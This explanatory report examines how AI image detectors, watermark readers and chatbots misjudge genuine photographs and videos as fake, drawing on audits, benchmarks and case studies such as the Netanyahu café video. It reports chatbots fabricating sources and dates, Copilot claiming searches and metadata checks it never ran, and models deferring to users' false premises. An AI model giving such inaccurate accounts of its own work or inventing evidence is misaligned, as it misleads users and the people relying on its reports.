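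ScamAI's website advertises 95.3% detection accuracy. If the tool wrongly flagged only 4.7% of genuine photographs like these, six or more errors in 15 would occur less than once in 20,000 such audits. The advertised figure is therefore a poor guide to these war photographs, though it may well be right for other material, and the website says that accuracy varies by media type.

The intervals also depend on the assumption that the 15 images resemble a random sample of the pictures a user might check. All 15 images concern one war and come from a few publishers, so the intervals understate the uncertainty about other pictures.

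*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) used a larger sample. Ali, of the Alan Turing Institute, used 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr by early 2014, before modern image generators existed, and 2,000 fakes made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on X. Hive limited the number of checks per day, so Ali ran it on only 200 photographs and 200 fakes. It flagged none of the photographs and caught 84% of the fakes. Based on zero errors in 200, the upper limit for Hive's false accusation rate is 1.83% on photographs of this kind.

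Hive's clean result in the NewsGuard audit was therefore probably not just luck. But old Flickr photographs lack the AI noise reduction and retouching that today's phones apply. Hive also gave a high fake score to the genuine café video of the Israeli prime minister.

Two freely available detectors did much worse on the same 200 photographs, wrongly flagging 11% and 19% of them. On all 2,000 photographs, they wrongly flagged 5.5% and 16.8%. The first detector's rate would rarely double in a random sample of 200, so those 200 may have been unusually hard for it.

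Ali also tested whether agreement between tools makes a verdict more trustworthy. He combined Hive, three open detectors and OpenAI's watermark reader on the set of 400 images. The last column applies his results to a user who sees one fake in every twenty pictures.

| Rule for calling an image fake | Genuine photos flagged | Fakes caught | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one method flags it | 28% | 98% | 84% |
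| At least two flag it | 2% | 91.5% | 29% |
| At least three flag it | 0% | 69% | 0% |

A single "fake" verdict that other tools contradict is weak evidence. Requiring a second tool to agree removes most false positives but misses slightly more fakes. This isn't clearly better than using one good tool. Compared with Hive alone, requiring two tools to agree caught 15 more fakes but mislabeled four real photographs, while Hive mislabeled none. Ali did not compare this approach with a single detector set to a stricter threshold, which might work as well.

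Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. At least two of the three open detectors wrongly flagged each of 33 photographs in the full collection. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such photographs would have been about 18.

### When a retouched photograph counts as AI-generated

The rates for light edits in the NewsGuard audit run from 27% to 93%. They can be treated as error rates only once someone decides what the right answer for a light edit was, and that choice changes the results considerably.

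| Tool | False accusations, if light edits are genuine | Missed fakes, if light edits are genuine | False accusations, if light edits are fake | Missed fakes, if light edits are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 67% | 20% | 40% | 13% |
| ZeroGPT | 50% | 7% | 20% | 13% |
| AI or Not | 47% | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Hive | 13% | 27% or 40% | 0% | 50% or 57% |
| Sightengine | 13% | 67% | 0% | 70% |

AI or Not makes few errors of either kind if relit photographs are classed as fake, but the same verdicts give a false accusation rate of 47% if they are classed as genuine.

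ScamAI says it flags any AI filter, while Sightengine's base model is meant to ignore light edits. The audit suggests that neither follows its own standard closely. ScamAI flagged 14 of the light edits but only 12 of the heavy ones, although the heavy ones involved at least as much use of AI. Sightengine flagged four light edits and five heavy ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Its founder, David Lissmyr, said the company has more advanced models that can catch lighter edits, but the base model also missed most of the heavy ones.

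One likely reason is that detectors respond to changes in pixels, which are a poor measure of changes in meaning. Relighting a photograph alters almost every pixel but may leave the event it shows intact, while changing the flag on a plane alters a small area but misleads viewers about whose plane it was. Image generators also often redraw a whole picture to make a small change, so harmless and deceptive edits could leave similar traces. A single "AI-generated" score can't separate them, wherever the company sets its threshold.

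There is a reasonable case for ScamAI's strictness, because a newsroom may want to know about any use of AI before it publishes a picture, and blurring the background of a war photograph could hide the building that shows where it was taken. The problem is the wording of the result. "This picture is AI-generated" invites people to conclude that the event never happened, when "someone used AI on this picture" would be correct for all 15 lightly edited photographs. Blachez and colleagues found that the tools do not show how much editing leads to an "AI-generated" verdict, so a user can't tell which of these claims a score supports.

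### Three explanations for a watermark on a real photo

People often treat a positive result from a watermark reader as nearly certain, with good reason. The reader looks for one specific signal, and its operator can set the threshold so that an unmarked picture rarely matches by chance. *SynthID-Image* reports tests of SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, at a threshold that gives one false positive per 1,000 unmarked images. The threshold was fixed to compare watermarks, so this rate doesn't measure how often Google's public tool is wrong. Even a rate this low would matter if watermark readers checked most content shared on the web, as the paper predicts. A reader with this setting would wrongly flag a million of every billion unmarked images.

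It is hard to tell why Google's SynthID detector flagged the five politicians' images that Full Fact reported on in October 2026. Full Fact calls them "apparently real", which is a fair reading of the posters' denials, but a politician may not know that an assistant retouched a photo or that a retouching app used AI.

A result like this can arise in three ways:

- The reader finds a watermark that isn't there, which is a detector error.
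- The watermark is there because someone made a small AI edit to a genuine photo, and people take the correct result to mean "fake".
- The reader works correctly, but the product around it gives the user the wrong result.

The denials don't show which of these explanations is correct. Google's update doesn't either, since a company might change its software in response to any of them. Calculating a false accusation rate from the five flagged images would also require knowing how many genuine images the detector cleared.

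### Errors by the reader itself

Ali provides the best measurement of a public watermark reader's error rate. OpenAI's reader, which looks for SynthID marks in images from OpenAI's tools, flagged none of the 200 Flickr photographs. As with Hive, the upper limit on the false positive rate is 1.83%, about 18 times the 0.1% rate at which Google tested SynthID-O. An auditor would need to test roughly 3,000 genuine photographs without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

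The reader found watermarks in only 36 of the 200 GPT-Image-2 images, all among the 55 posted on or after 25 April 2026. OpenAI had apparently begun adding the watermark almost a month before it announced this on 19 May. Such a reader can therefore wrongly flag very few genuine images and still miss most fakes.

*Novel Vulnerability Report* (Berg, 2026) describes a possible detector error. Georg Berg, a photojournalist, told Google that he had taken a picture with a Canon camera and edited it in Adobe Lightroom without generative AI, adjusting the exposure and sharpening selected areas by hand. Gemini nevertheless returned the message "Most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI." The file had a valid C2PA record of his edits. Berg proposed that Google compare SynthID results with such records, but its AI vulnerability reporting programme rejected his submission.

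Berg's account is detailed, but it concerns one picture and nobody has confirmed it. He says the tool mistook sharp textures and the edges of the edited areas for traces of AI. An ordinary detector could easily make that mistake, but the explanation is less convincing for a watermark reader, which looks for a deliberately hidden pattern. Part of the explanation also came from Gemini, which may not have accurate information about how the watermark reader works. A fault in the chatbot could have produced the same message.

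There is less evidence about how often other companies' readers wrongly flag genuine content. EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union publication, surveyed the tools that had appeared by summer 2026. Meta's reader looks for the company's own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's covers ByteDance products such as CapCut. All the weaknesses the survey lists for these readers concern missed fakes. For example, Reuters found that Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. These results don't measure how often the tools flag genuine pictures.

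### Correct readings that people take to mean "fake"

A watermark reader that makes no errors can still lead people to reject genuine photographs, because a SynthID mark doesn't show how much of a file AI made. The same is true of videos. Google's Gemini help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that the chatbot reports which sections of a video contain the mark, but that the mark may not be present throughout a section. A positive result for a one-minute video could therefore come from a few altered seconds.

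Ordinary photo apps can add watermarks to family snapshots. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) announced that Google Photos would watermark pictures that users change with Reimagine, a generative editing tool. Some edits are too small to mark, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background. Google Photos also shows information from provenance records, including the label "Edited with AI tools" on pictures altered with features such as Magic Eraser, which removes unwanted objects and fills the gap with new pixels. The same label could appear whether a user removed a stranger from the edge of a protest photo, which would not change what the photo proves about the protest, or a weapon from someone's hand.

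A better watermark reader can't solve this problem. Suppose that 5% of the pictures people check are fake, that every fake has a watermark, and that 3% of the genuine pictures have one because of a light edit. Even if the reader makes no errors, 36% of the pictures it flags will be genuine. The 3% is invented, but it is 30 times the false positive rate at which Google tested SynthID-O. As AI editing becomes more common, correct readings of lightly edited pictures could become the main source of false accusations based on watermarks.

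It also means that someone can discredit a genuine photograph without forging a watermark. A trivial edit with an editing tool that adds one can be enough, if people take the mark as proof that the whole scene is invented. The best answer to such a claim is an earlier, unenhanced copy, like the one AFP found of the pilot photo from Kuwait.

### Faults between the reader and the user

Schenk found the clearest product fault in July 2026 while checking a video for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. Gemini first reported that the video had a SynthID mark, then reported in later conversations that it did not. To find out why, he made a picture and a video with Google's AI and took a picture and a video with a camera. In each of four separate conversations, he uploaded one genuine file and one AI-made file, with the genuine file first in two conversations and second in the other two.

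In all four conversations, Gemini repeated its first result for the second file. It gave correct results for the AI-made files when they came first, so the watermark reader evidently worked. Each time, Gemini briefly displayed a notice that it was connecting to the verification tool, which suggests the results got mixed up after that step. Several of Schenk's colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. It also occurred when the first file was an image and the second a video.

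If a user checked a fake first, Gemini wrongly flagged the next genuine photo, and if a genuine photo came first, it wrongly cleared the next fake. This is a serious problem for fact-checkers, who may well check a doctored picture and then upload the original for comparison. Google reported a fix on 16 July, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm it. Results from before that date are unreliable if the user had already checked another file in the same conversation.

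Gemini had given inconsistent answers before. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted a version of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes three attempts to check the White House picture with Gemini. The first answer was that SynthID indicated the use of Google's AI. The second called the picture authentic and did not mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. The third was that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the picture.

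The picture was doctored, so none of these answers was a case of genuine media being called fake. They do show that a single answer from the chatbot, positive or negative, may not be repeatable. The first and third answers contradict each other about the same file, so at least one was wrong, but the reporters had no independent watermark reader to determine which. A Google spokesperson said nobody at the company could reproduce the first result. The fault that Schenk later identified doesn't obviously explain that result, because Gemini gave different results for the unaltered and doctored versions in the same answer.

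Users can now check for this type of fault on the public SynthID website, which Novak tried in October 2026. It takes uploads directly, without a conversation in which an earlier file could interfere. If Gemini reports a mark and the website finds none, the user should suspect the chatbot before the photograph. If both find a mark, the next step is to look for the original file or the earliest available copy. An original without a mark would suggest that a later edit added the mark. A mark on an untouched camera file would be much stronger evidence of a detector error, and Berg's offer to send Google his unedited original would have allowed this test.

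## Tests of chatbots asked whether a picture is real

Without a watermark to read, a chatbot has to judge a picture by what it shows and what it can find about it online. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes how chatbots did this in a study by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. A reverse image search tool such as TinEye turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for a match in its database. The chatbots instead described the picture in words, searched the web for those words, refined the search and wrote an answer, although GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search.

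Wrong attributions arise because one description can fit many pictures. One ChatGPT model said a photo of a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco came from wartime Ukraine, apparently because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits photos from both places. Grok saw a European number plate and a shirt that said "Venice Beach" in a photo of the 2024 Valencia floods and concluded that the photo showed Venice, Italy. Perplexity identified the same photo correctly from the number plate, the buildings and the muddy water, but it got none of the other nine photos in the test right. When a chatbot got the place wrong, it usually got the date and photographer wrong too.

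Chatbots can help work out where a picture was taken when it has no copy online and a fingerprint search finds nothing, because they can read a blurred street sign or recognise a style of building. Investigators at Bellingcat found that several ChatGPT models were better than Google Lens at working out where photos were taken.

The same method can also lead a chatbot to call a genuine picture fake. If the search finds nothing, the chatbot may infer that nobody published the picture and that it was therefore invented. GPT-5 called a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because it had not found the photo at any reputable outlet, adding that "such a striking scene—if real—would likely appear in press coverage".

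The strength of that argument depends on how many published photos the search can find. If it finds 19 in 20, it misses a published photo one time in 20 but never finds a match for an unpublished one, so a missing match is 20 times as likely for an unpublished picture. If it finds only one in 20, a missing match is just 1.05 times as likely and is almost no evidence that the picture is unpublished. Even a perfect search can't find a published copy of a photo that a bystander took an hour ago.

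*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) reports that a language model that searched for evidence about news videos made the same mistake, treating a lack of evidence as proof that an event had not happened. A second model, which judged the videos by their content alone, too readily classed unusual but genuine events as fake. In one case, it wrongly called a video fake partly because it treated 29 February 2024 as a date that did not exist.

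### What the Tow Center's 280 queries show

The Tow Center gave ten news photos by agency photojournalists to seven chatbots (ChatGPT with o4-mini-high, ChatGPT with GPT-5, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot). It asked whether each photo was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of the 280 answers (5%) had the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5 got all three right just over a quarter of the time, so if each chatbot gave 40 of the answers, about 11 of those 14 came from GPT-5.

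An answer could fail just by naming the wrong photographer, so not all of the other 266 answers called a photo fake. CJR gives no total for "AI-generated" verdicts, but it reports that each chatbot called at least one photo AI-generated and that o4-mini-high, the worst, did so for six. The seven chatbots therefore made this error on between 12 and 36 of the 70 chatbot-photo pairs, or 17% to 51%.

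The rate per answer could be lower, because the chatbots were inconsistent. Some called a downloaded photo AI-generated but a screenshot of it real, or the other way round. They also gave unreliable accounts of their own methods. Copilot said it had extracted camera metadata from a screenshot that contained none and had run several reverse image searches. It then misidentified a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar as showing St Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

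### False accusation rates for portraits and documents

*LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues, June 2025) tested four models on 30 genuine pictures of people. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 27 as real, GPT-4o recognised 25, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 23 and Grok 3 recognised 17. The models could also answer "inconclusive", so their false accusation rates were at most 10%, 17%, 23% and 43% respectively. They had the most trouble with polished pictures. Grok, for example, recognised all ten ordinary video frames but only two of ten studio portraits. Gemini did best mainly because it called most pictures real, including most of the fakes.

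Newer models are much better at telling genuine portraits from AI-made ones. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 66 genuine portraits and 132 AI-made versions of them. Each model first saw four labelled examples and then judged one picture at a time, as 1,667 adults had done in an earlier study. With genuine and fake portraits weighted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 92.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 88.6%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Over five further runs with different examples, the two models averaged 92.1% and 91.9%.

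The published accuracy figures also give each model's two error rates. The last column shows the result of applying those rates when one in twenty of a user's pictures is fake.

| Judge | Genuine portraits called AI | AI portraits called real | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 of 66 (68%) | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 of 66 (23%) | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 66 (17%) | 10% | 78% |
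| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 66 (2%) | 13% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 66 (2%) | 82% | 61% |
| Adults | 14% | 15% | 76% |

Claude Fable 5 caught every fake, but it called almost a quarter of the genuine portraits AI-generated. GPT-5.6 Sol missed some fakes but made that mistake with only one of the 66 genuine portraits. This difference matters a lot to someone who mostly checks genuine pictures. However, one error in 66 is consistent with a true rate as high as 8%, and at that rate nearly two thirds of the pictures GPT-5.6 Sol called AI-generated for such a person would be genuine.

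The 23% for Claude Fable 5 is probably too high because it comes from the model's worst run. Its average accuracy of 91.9% over the other five runs implies that it wrongly flagged at most about 16% of genuine portraits in those runs. Across all six runs, the 19 models changed their verdict at least once on about 26% of the pictures, and Claude Fable 5 did so on 11%. Some of these changes were random, since some models also changed their answers when Kim and colleagues repeated an identical prompt.

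The paper's full title says that the models have not overtaken people's "calibration", which here means an even balance between "real" and "AI" verdicts. The two leading models were fairly well calibrated in the usual sense of confidence matching accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was about six points below its accuracy. Both were roughly nine points more confident when right than when wrong. Older models did worse. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, averaged 87.5% confidence but only 58.3% accuracy.

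The reasons that models give for their verdicts are less useful than their confidence. Nearly half of the explanations mentioned overly smooth features. On AI portraits, answers that mentioned smoothness were right 24 percentage points more often than average, but on genuine portraits they were right 78 points less often. Models that answer "AI" tend to describe the skin as too smooth, whether or not they are right. Among "AI" verdicts alone, those that cited smoothness were right 12 points more often than the rest, so a mention of smoothness is weak evidence that the verdict is correct. But a user who treats it as independent confirmation counts much of the same evidence twice.

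The genuine portraits came from FFHQ, which some models may have seen in training, so those models' false accusation rates may be higher on unfamiliar portraits.

*SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 450 real notices, receipts, certificates, screenshots and similar items. The false accusation rate averaged 17.1%, but ranged from 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79.6% for the small open model Llama 3.2 11B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 2.2% of these items, compared with 17% of the portraits in Kim and colleagues' test. The two tests also used different prompts, but a low rate on documents doesn't guarantee a low rate on faces.

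People caught more of the fake documents than most models did, but they also called more of the real ones fake. Twenty students judged a sample of 100 real and 100 generated items, with five students assigned to each item. Individually, they caught 60.2% of the generated items, about twice the models' average of 31.2%, but they called 35.8% of the real ones AI-generated. Taking the majority vote on each item reduced that error rate to 27%, still above the models' average. The researchers had edited some of the real items to add styles that web searches seldom turned up, such as scans or cropped views, so a few of these errors may have been reactions to the edits.

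In *Beyond Generation* (October 2026), Salamon, Franqueira and Li tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 on 50 genuine portraits and 350 generated ones. Accuracy on single pictures ranged from 56.8% for Seed 1.6 to 78.8% for GPT-5.2. These figures reflect both genuine pictures judged fake and generated pictures judged real, and the study gives no separate error rate for the genuine ones.

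Their second experiment is more informative about false accusations. Each model saw one genuine and one generated portrait and had to pick the fake, so every wrong answer called a genuine photograph fake. GPT-5.2 picked the genuine portrait in 17.5% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 in 54.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Gemini 2.5's error rate was 79% when Gemini 3 had generated the fake. These figures can't be compared with the rates in the table, because choosing between two pictures is a different task from judging one. They do show that some models mistook recent fakes for the genuine portrait more often than not.

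Salamon and colleagues also checked the models' explanations for ten pictures and found no invented flaws, even when the verdict was wrong. They took this as a sign of genuine forensic reasoning, but the sample was small and only one researcher checked the explanations. Kim and colleagues' results suggest instead that a model can find something plausible to say in support of either verdict.

### Chatbots that vouch for fakes

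In many of the best-known chatbot failures, the chatbot called a fake picture real. *AI's blind spot*, published by AFP in November 2025, describes a picture that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker wanted over a corruption scandal, in Portugal. Google's AI Mode said it was authentic, but AFP traced it to a web developer who had made it with Google's own image generator. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also called a picture of a protest march in Pakistan-administered Kashmir authentic, but AFP found that it had been made with Gemini. Because AFP started from viral fakes, its cases can't be used to estimate how often the same chatbots call genuine pictures fake.

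Full Fact began a more systematic trial in February 2026. Shortly before publishing each fact check, its reporters asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok a neutrally worded question about the claim, and they asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. In 19 of these, a chatbot said that fabricated, edited or staged material was genuine, such as an AI-made picture of Jewish charity ambulances on fire. In another 11, a chatbot gave the wrong place, date or event for real footage.

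Only two of the 39 errors involved calling real footage AI-generated, and both concerned the same video. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact's article appeared. Somebody had shared the footage with a false caption, so the chatbot was right to doubt the claim but gave the wrong reason.

Two of 39 can't be read as a false accusation rate, because fact-checkers mostly investigate false claims, so the trial included little genuine material. Google also objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures. This is a serious objection to a test of visual judgement, since a model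 that can't open a link has to rely on the words around it. The trial is better evidence that chatbots can mislead people about current events than that they misjudge pictures.

Controlled tests also found more missed fakes than false accusations, at least for documents. On *SYNCRED-BENCH*, 14 of the 15 models had a higher miss rate than false accusation rate, and the average model missed 69% of the fakes. Results for portraits were mixed, with at least nine of the 19 models Kim and colleagues tested leaning towards "real" and at least four, including all three Claude models, leaning towards "AI". The bias depends on both the model and the kind of picture. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, leaned slightly towards "AI" on portraits but missed 45% of the fake documents.

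A model that tends to answer "real" can still produce more false alarms than missed fakes when most items are genuine. On *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Grok 4.3 missed 83% of fakes and wrongly flagged 15% of genuine items. At those rates, in a set of 1,000 items with 50 fakes, it would miss about 42 fakes and wrongly flag about 145 genuine items.

### Whether a leading question shifts the verdict

A person who dislikes a photograph may ask a chatbot "why is this fake?" instead of "is this real?". The wording probably affects the answer, though the evidence is indirect. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested models on pictures that conflict with common sense, paired with text that described them wrongly. GPT-5.1 answered only 7.9% of the questions correctly, even with a prompt instructing it to trust the picture over the text. The pictures were hard even without the text, and no model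 scored above 56.3% on them alone.

GPT-5.1's accuracy rose to 84.2% in the best arrangement, in which one step described the picture without seeing the text and a later step weighed that description against the text. Accuracy was 20.5 points lower when the describing step could see the text. The misleading text therefore seems to affect how the model describes the picture as well as the conclusion it draws.

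*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) lists signs that a model is deferring to a mistaken user. The model may describe visual details in a way that fits the user's belief. It may also work out the right answer and then switch to the user's wrong one without citing anything new in the picture. With a genuine photo, the first sign would be that the chatbot starts describing shadows as "unnatural" after the user has called the photo fake.

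Neither study asked about authenticity, and some changes of wording have little effect. When Kim and colleagues told four models to answer as a typical person in their twenties or sixties would, accuracy changed by less than four points. A direct test would show models the same genuine photographs with a neutral question, a question that suggests the photo is fake and a question that assumes it is real. If suggesting that the photo is fake raised the false accusation rate, published rates from neutral prompts would be too low for users who already suspect a fake.

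Chatbots sometimes reject a question's premise even when it is true. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, *WIRED* asked several chatbots why the United States had done so. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT as answering "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* notes that Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

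### Real events that a model has never heard of

A language model's training data ends on a certain date, called its cut-off, and so includes nothing about later events. If the model also treats the present as close to its cut-off, a genuine report or photograph of an event from the following year looks fabricated to it.

*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* includes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's account of trying an early version of Gemini 3 in November 2025. The model would not accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it real articles and images from that year, it accused him of making them with AI and cited small details in Google image search thumbnails as "dead giveaways". He then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model acknowledged that he had been right.

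This is one anecdote about an early version, possibly with outdated instructions, but it shows how the error can work. The model classified the pictures as fake because of their date, then listed visual flaws to support that conclusion. A user who saw only the list of flaws could not have known that the date was the reason.

A chatbot may still doubt genuine evidence when it can search the web. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 produced before its answers. In that reasoning, the model described genuine 2026 news it had found as satire, a simulation or a test. Its final answers were still usually sensible, so doubts in the reasoning don't necessarily lead a model to tell the user that genuine evidence is fake.

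In the Maduro case, *WIRED* attributed the denials to the training cut-off, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the product had failed to search when it should have. When the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT two days after the raid, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly, although its training data had almost certainly not changed. Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to put less effort into the answer.

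Both explanations can be true. The model's training data ends before the event, and the model doesn't search for newer information. Only the missing search is easy to fix, and a company that advertises live search can reasonably be expected to fix it.

A model with no information about recent events doesn't always reject reports of them. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) studied forecasting systems that read news articles before making a prediction. When asked about a single article, the model could not tell invented news from genuine news if it dated from after the model's cut-off. Yet the systems mostly accepted what they read, and gave the invented event as the reason for their prediction in 77% to 95% of forecasts, depending on the system. The model did much better at spotting inventions when told that exactly one of five passages was invented. It then picked the right one 94% of the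 time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

A model that can't check a recent event may therefore reject genuine news in one setting and accept invented news in another. Tests on old FFHQ portraits can't measure either tendency, because judging those photographs doesn't require knowledge of recent events. To measure the effect, researchers would need to show a model genuine news photographs from before and after its training cut-off, both with and without search. If the false accusation rate were higher only for newer photographs shown without search, the cut-off would be the likely cause.

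## Case reports: genuine evidence that machine verdicts helped to discredit

Tests of detectors and chatbots end with the system's answer. Case reports show what happens after a wrong answer, when some people post it and others have to show that the evidence was real. They can also help establish whether a machine started the doubt or people cited it to support a doubt they already held. This differs across four cases from 2025 and 2026.

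### National Guard troops asleep in Los Angeles

In June 2025, President Trump sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. On 9 June the *San Francisco Chronicle* published two photographs of Guard members sleeping on a crowded floor. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted them on X the same day and told Trump that he had sent the troops "without fuel, food, water or a place to sleep".

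One of the first people to reply asked why the pictures were so grainy and attached a screenshot of an answer from ChatGPT. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that ChatGPT placed the soldiers at Kabul airport during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan. The answer also gave a title for the set of photos, a date for the picture (19 August 2021), a publication date three days later and a source, the US military's image archive. All of this was wrong. Other X users repeated the claim. Grok also linked the photos to Afghanistan, although the Daily Dot quotes an answer in which Grok told another user that they were real.

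A separate accusation was that the photographs were AI-generated. One X user drew four red arrows on a blurry copy, and Laura Loomer, a commentator close to Trump, spread the claim. Miller (2025), in *NO EVIDENCE Newsom Used AI Image Of National Guard Troops*, found that the arrows only pointed at sleeping soldiers' heads. Nobody is known to have cited a detector for this accusation, and detectors helped to refute it. Dirks (2025), writing for NewsGuard, ran both pictures through Hive, which gave a 0.1% chance that either was AI-generated.

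ChatGPT therefore played a different part in the two accusations. People made the AI claim themselves, though Miller suggests, without direct evidence of a link, that it may have grown out of ChatGPT's mistake. The Afghanistan claim seems to have come from ChatGPT. The user was already suspicious of the grain, but without the place, two dates and official source that ChatGPT gave her, she could have said only that the pictures looked odd.

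The forensic expert Hany Farid gives a slightly different account in Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025). He says people questioned the photo first, and ChatGPT then told some of them it was fake. But the chatbot answers that fact-checkers published describe it as a real photograph from another place and year. Either answer would have supported the charge that Newsom was deceiving people.

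ChatGPT's claim was fairly easy to check because it was so specific. Lead Stories' *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) describes a search of the military archive for evacuation photos published on the date ChatGPT had given. The search found 78 images, and neither photograph was among them. Reverse image searches found no copies from before 9 June. These checks made the Kabul story untenable but couldn't show where the soldiers were. CBS News' *Fake videos and conspiracies fuel falsehoods about Los Angeles protests* placed them at a loading dock in a Los Angeles federal building by matching signs and pillars in the photographs to images of the dock that the military had released. A spokesperson for the US Northern Command then confirmed that the picture was authentic.

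Axios' *Troops deployed to LA have nowhere to sleep and lack supplies* (2025) dates the *Chronicle*'s publication to the evening of 9 June, so the false claims appeared within hours. Tuquero's correction came out the next day. The user who had posted the screenshot withdrew the claim, writing that she hadn't meant "to start picture-gate". But Dirks found that a post with ChatGPT's answer had 214,300 views within two days, and Loomer's post had 341,000.

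Both companies have released new models since June 2025. A current model may well identify the photographs correctly, if only because it can find the articles that corrected the mistake, so asking it now would reveal little about the answers people got then.

### Netanyahu in the café

The rumour that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died was several days old when he posted the café video. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traces it to claims on 9 March 2026 that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother. Speculation grew when Netanyahu missed a meeting on 11 March. He gave a press briefing on 12 March, and by the next day people were posting a still in which he seemed to have six fingers. PolitiFact concluded that a trick of the light had made part of his palm look like a finger.

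Grok gave contradictory answers about whether the Israeli prime minister's hand had six fingers. One answer on 13 March was that the hand "clearly shows six fingers" (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*). The Free Press Journal reports another answer, that he did not have six fingers and the apparent extra one was an optical illusion.

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café outside Jerusalem that showed him ordering coffee, joking about the rumours and holding up both hands. That day Grok replied to a user that it was "100% sure" the video was a deepfake. The reply, quoted by NDTV, gave as reasons that a prime minister would hardly discuss secret operations in a café and that "No real event like this exists or was reported anywhere." GPT-5 had rejected the Reuters photo from Gaza on similar grounds.

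Other users posted a screenshot of Hive's 96.9% score. Blachez and colleagues found anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts presenting it as proof that Netanyahu was dead. Hive did not answer two emails about the result.

The blurred background that probably caused Hive's error may have come from the phone's camera rather than a filter or light edit. Experts who examined the video for WITNESS thought it had been filmed in portrait mode, which blurs the background automatically. If they were right, anyone's video filmed with that setting could get a high score without being edited.

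Several people authenticated the video in different ways:

- The café posted its own pictures of the visit.
- Tuquero matched beams and shelves in the video to footage of the café from September 2025.
- GetReal Security, a company that Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound.
- Subrahmanian and Postiglione, two of the researchers behind the study of home videos, got mixed results but showed that a screen on the counter displayed a date in 2026, not 2024 as sceptics had claimed.
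- WITNESS sent the video to three independent teams, who tested lip movements, gaze, facial motion and possible face swaps and judged it very likely authentic.

The café's pictures were online the same day, and GetReal's analysis followed a day later. Chowdhury published the WITNESS result on 20 March, five days after the video appeared. By then Netanyahu had posted two more videos. In the first, a ring seemed to vanish from his finger, probably because of compression, and X users added a Community Note warning that the footage was fake.

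The doubt came before the Hive score, which people used to support what they already believed. Grok's part is harder to separate from that doubt, because its replies supported the six-finger claim two days before the café video existed. Chowdhury describes a loop in which people doubt a video, get a machine verdict that supports their doubt, and cite it to convince others. The order of the posts fits this account. Chowdhury also says that people believed Netanyahu less with each video, but offers no poll or other measure of belief. Tuquero reports that the words "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count would include posts mocking or refuting the rumour.

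### The graves at Minab

Iranian authorities reported that the strike on the Minab school on 28 February 2026 killed around 170 people, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Footage from the site spread the same day. When X users asked Grok about it, Grok labelled it as footage of the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, according to *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) by ASL19, an organisation that works on internet freedom in Iran.

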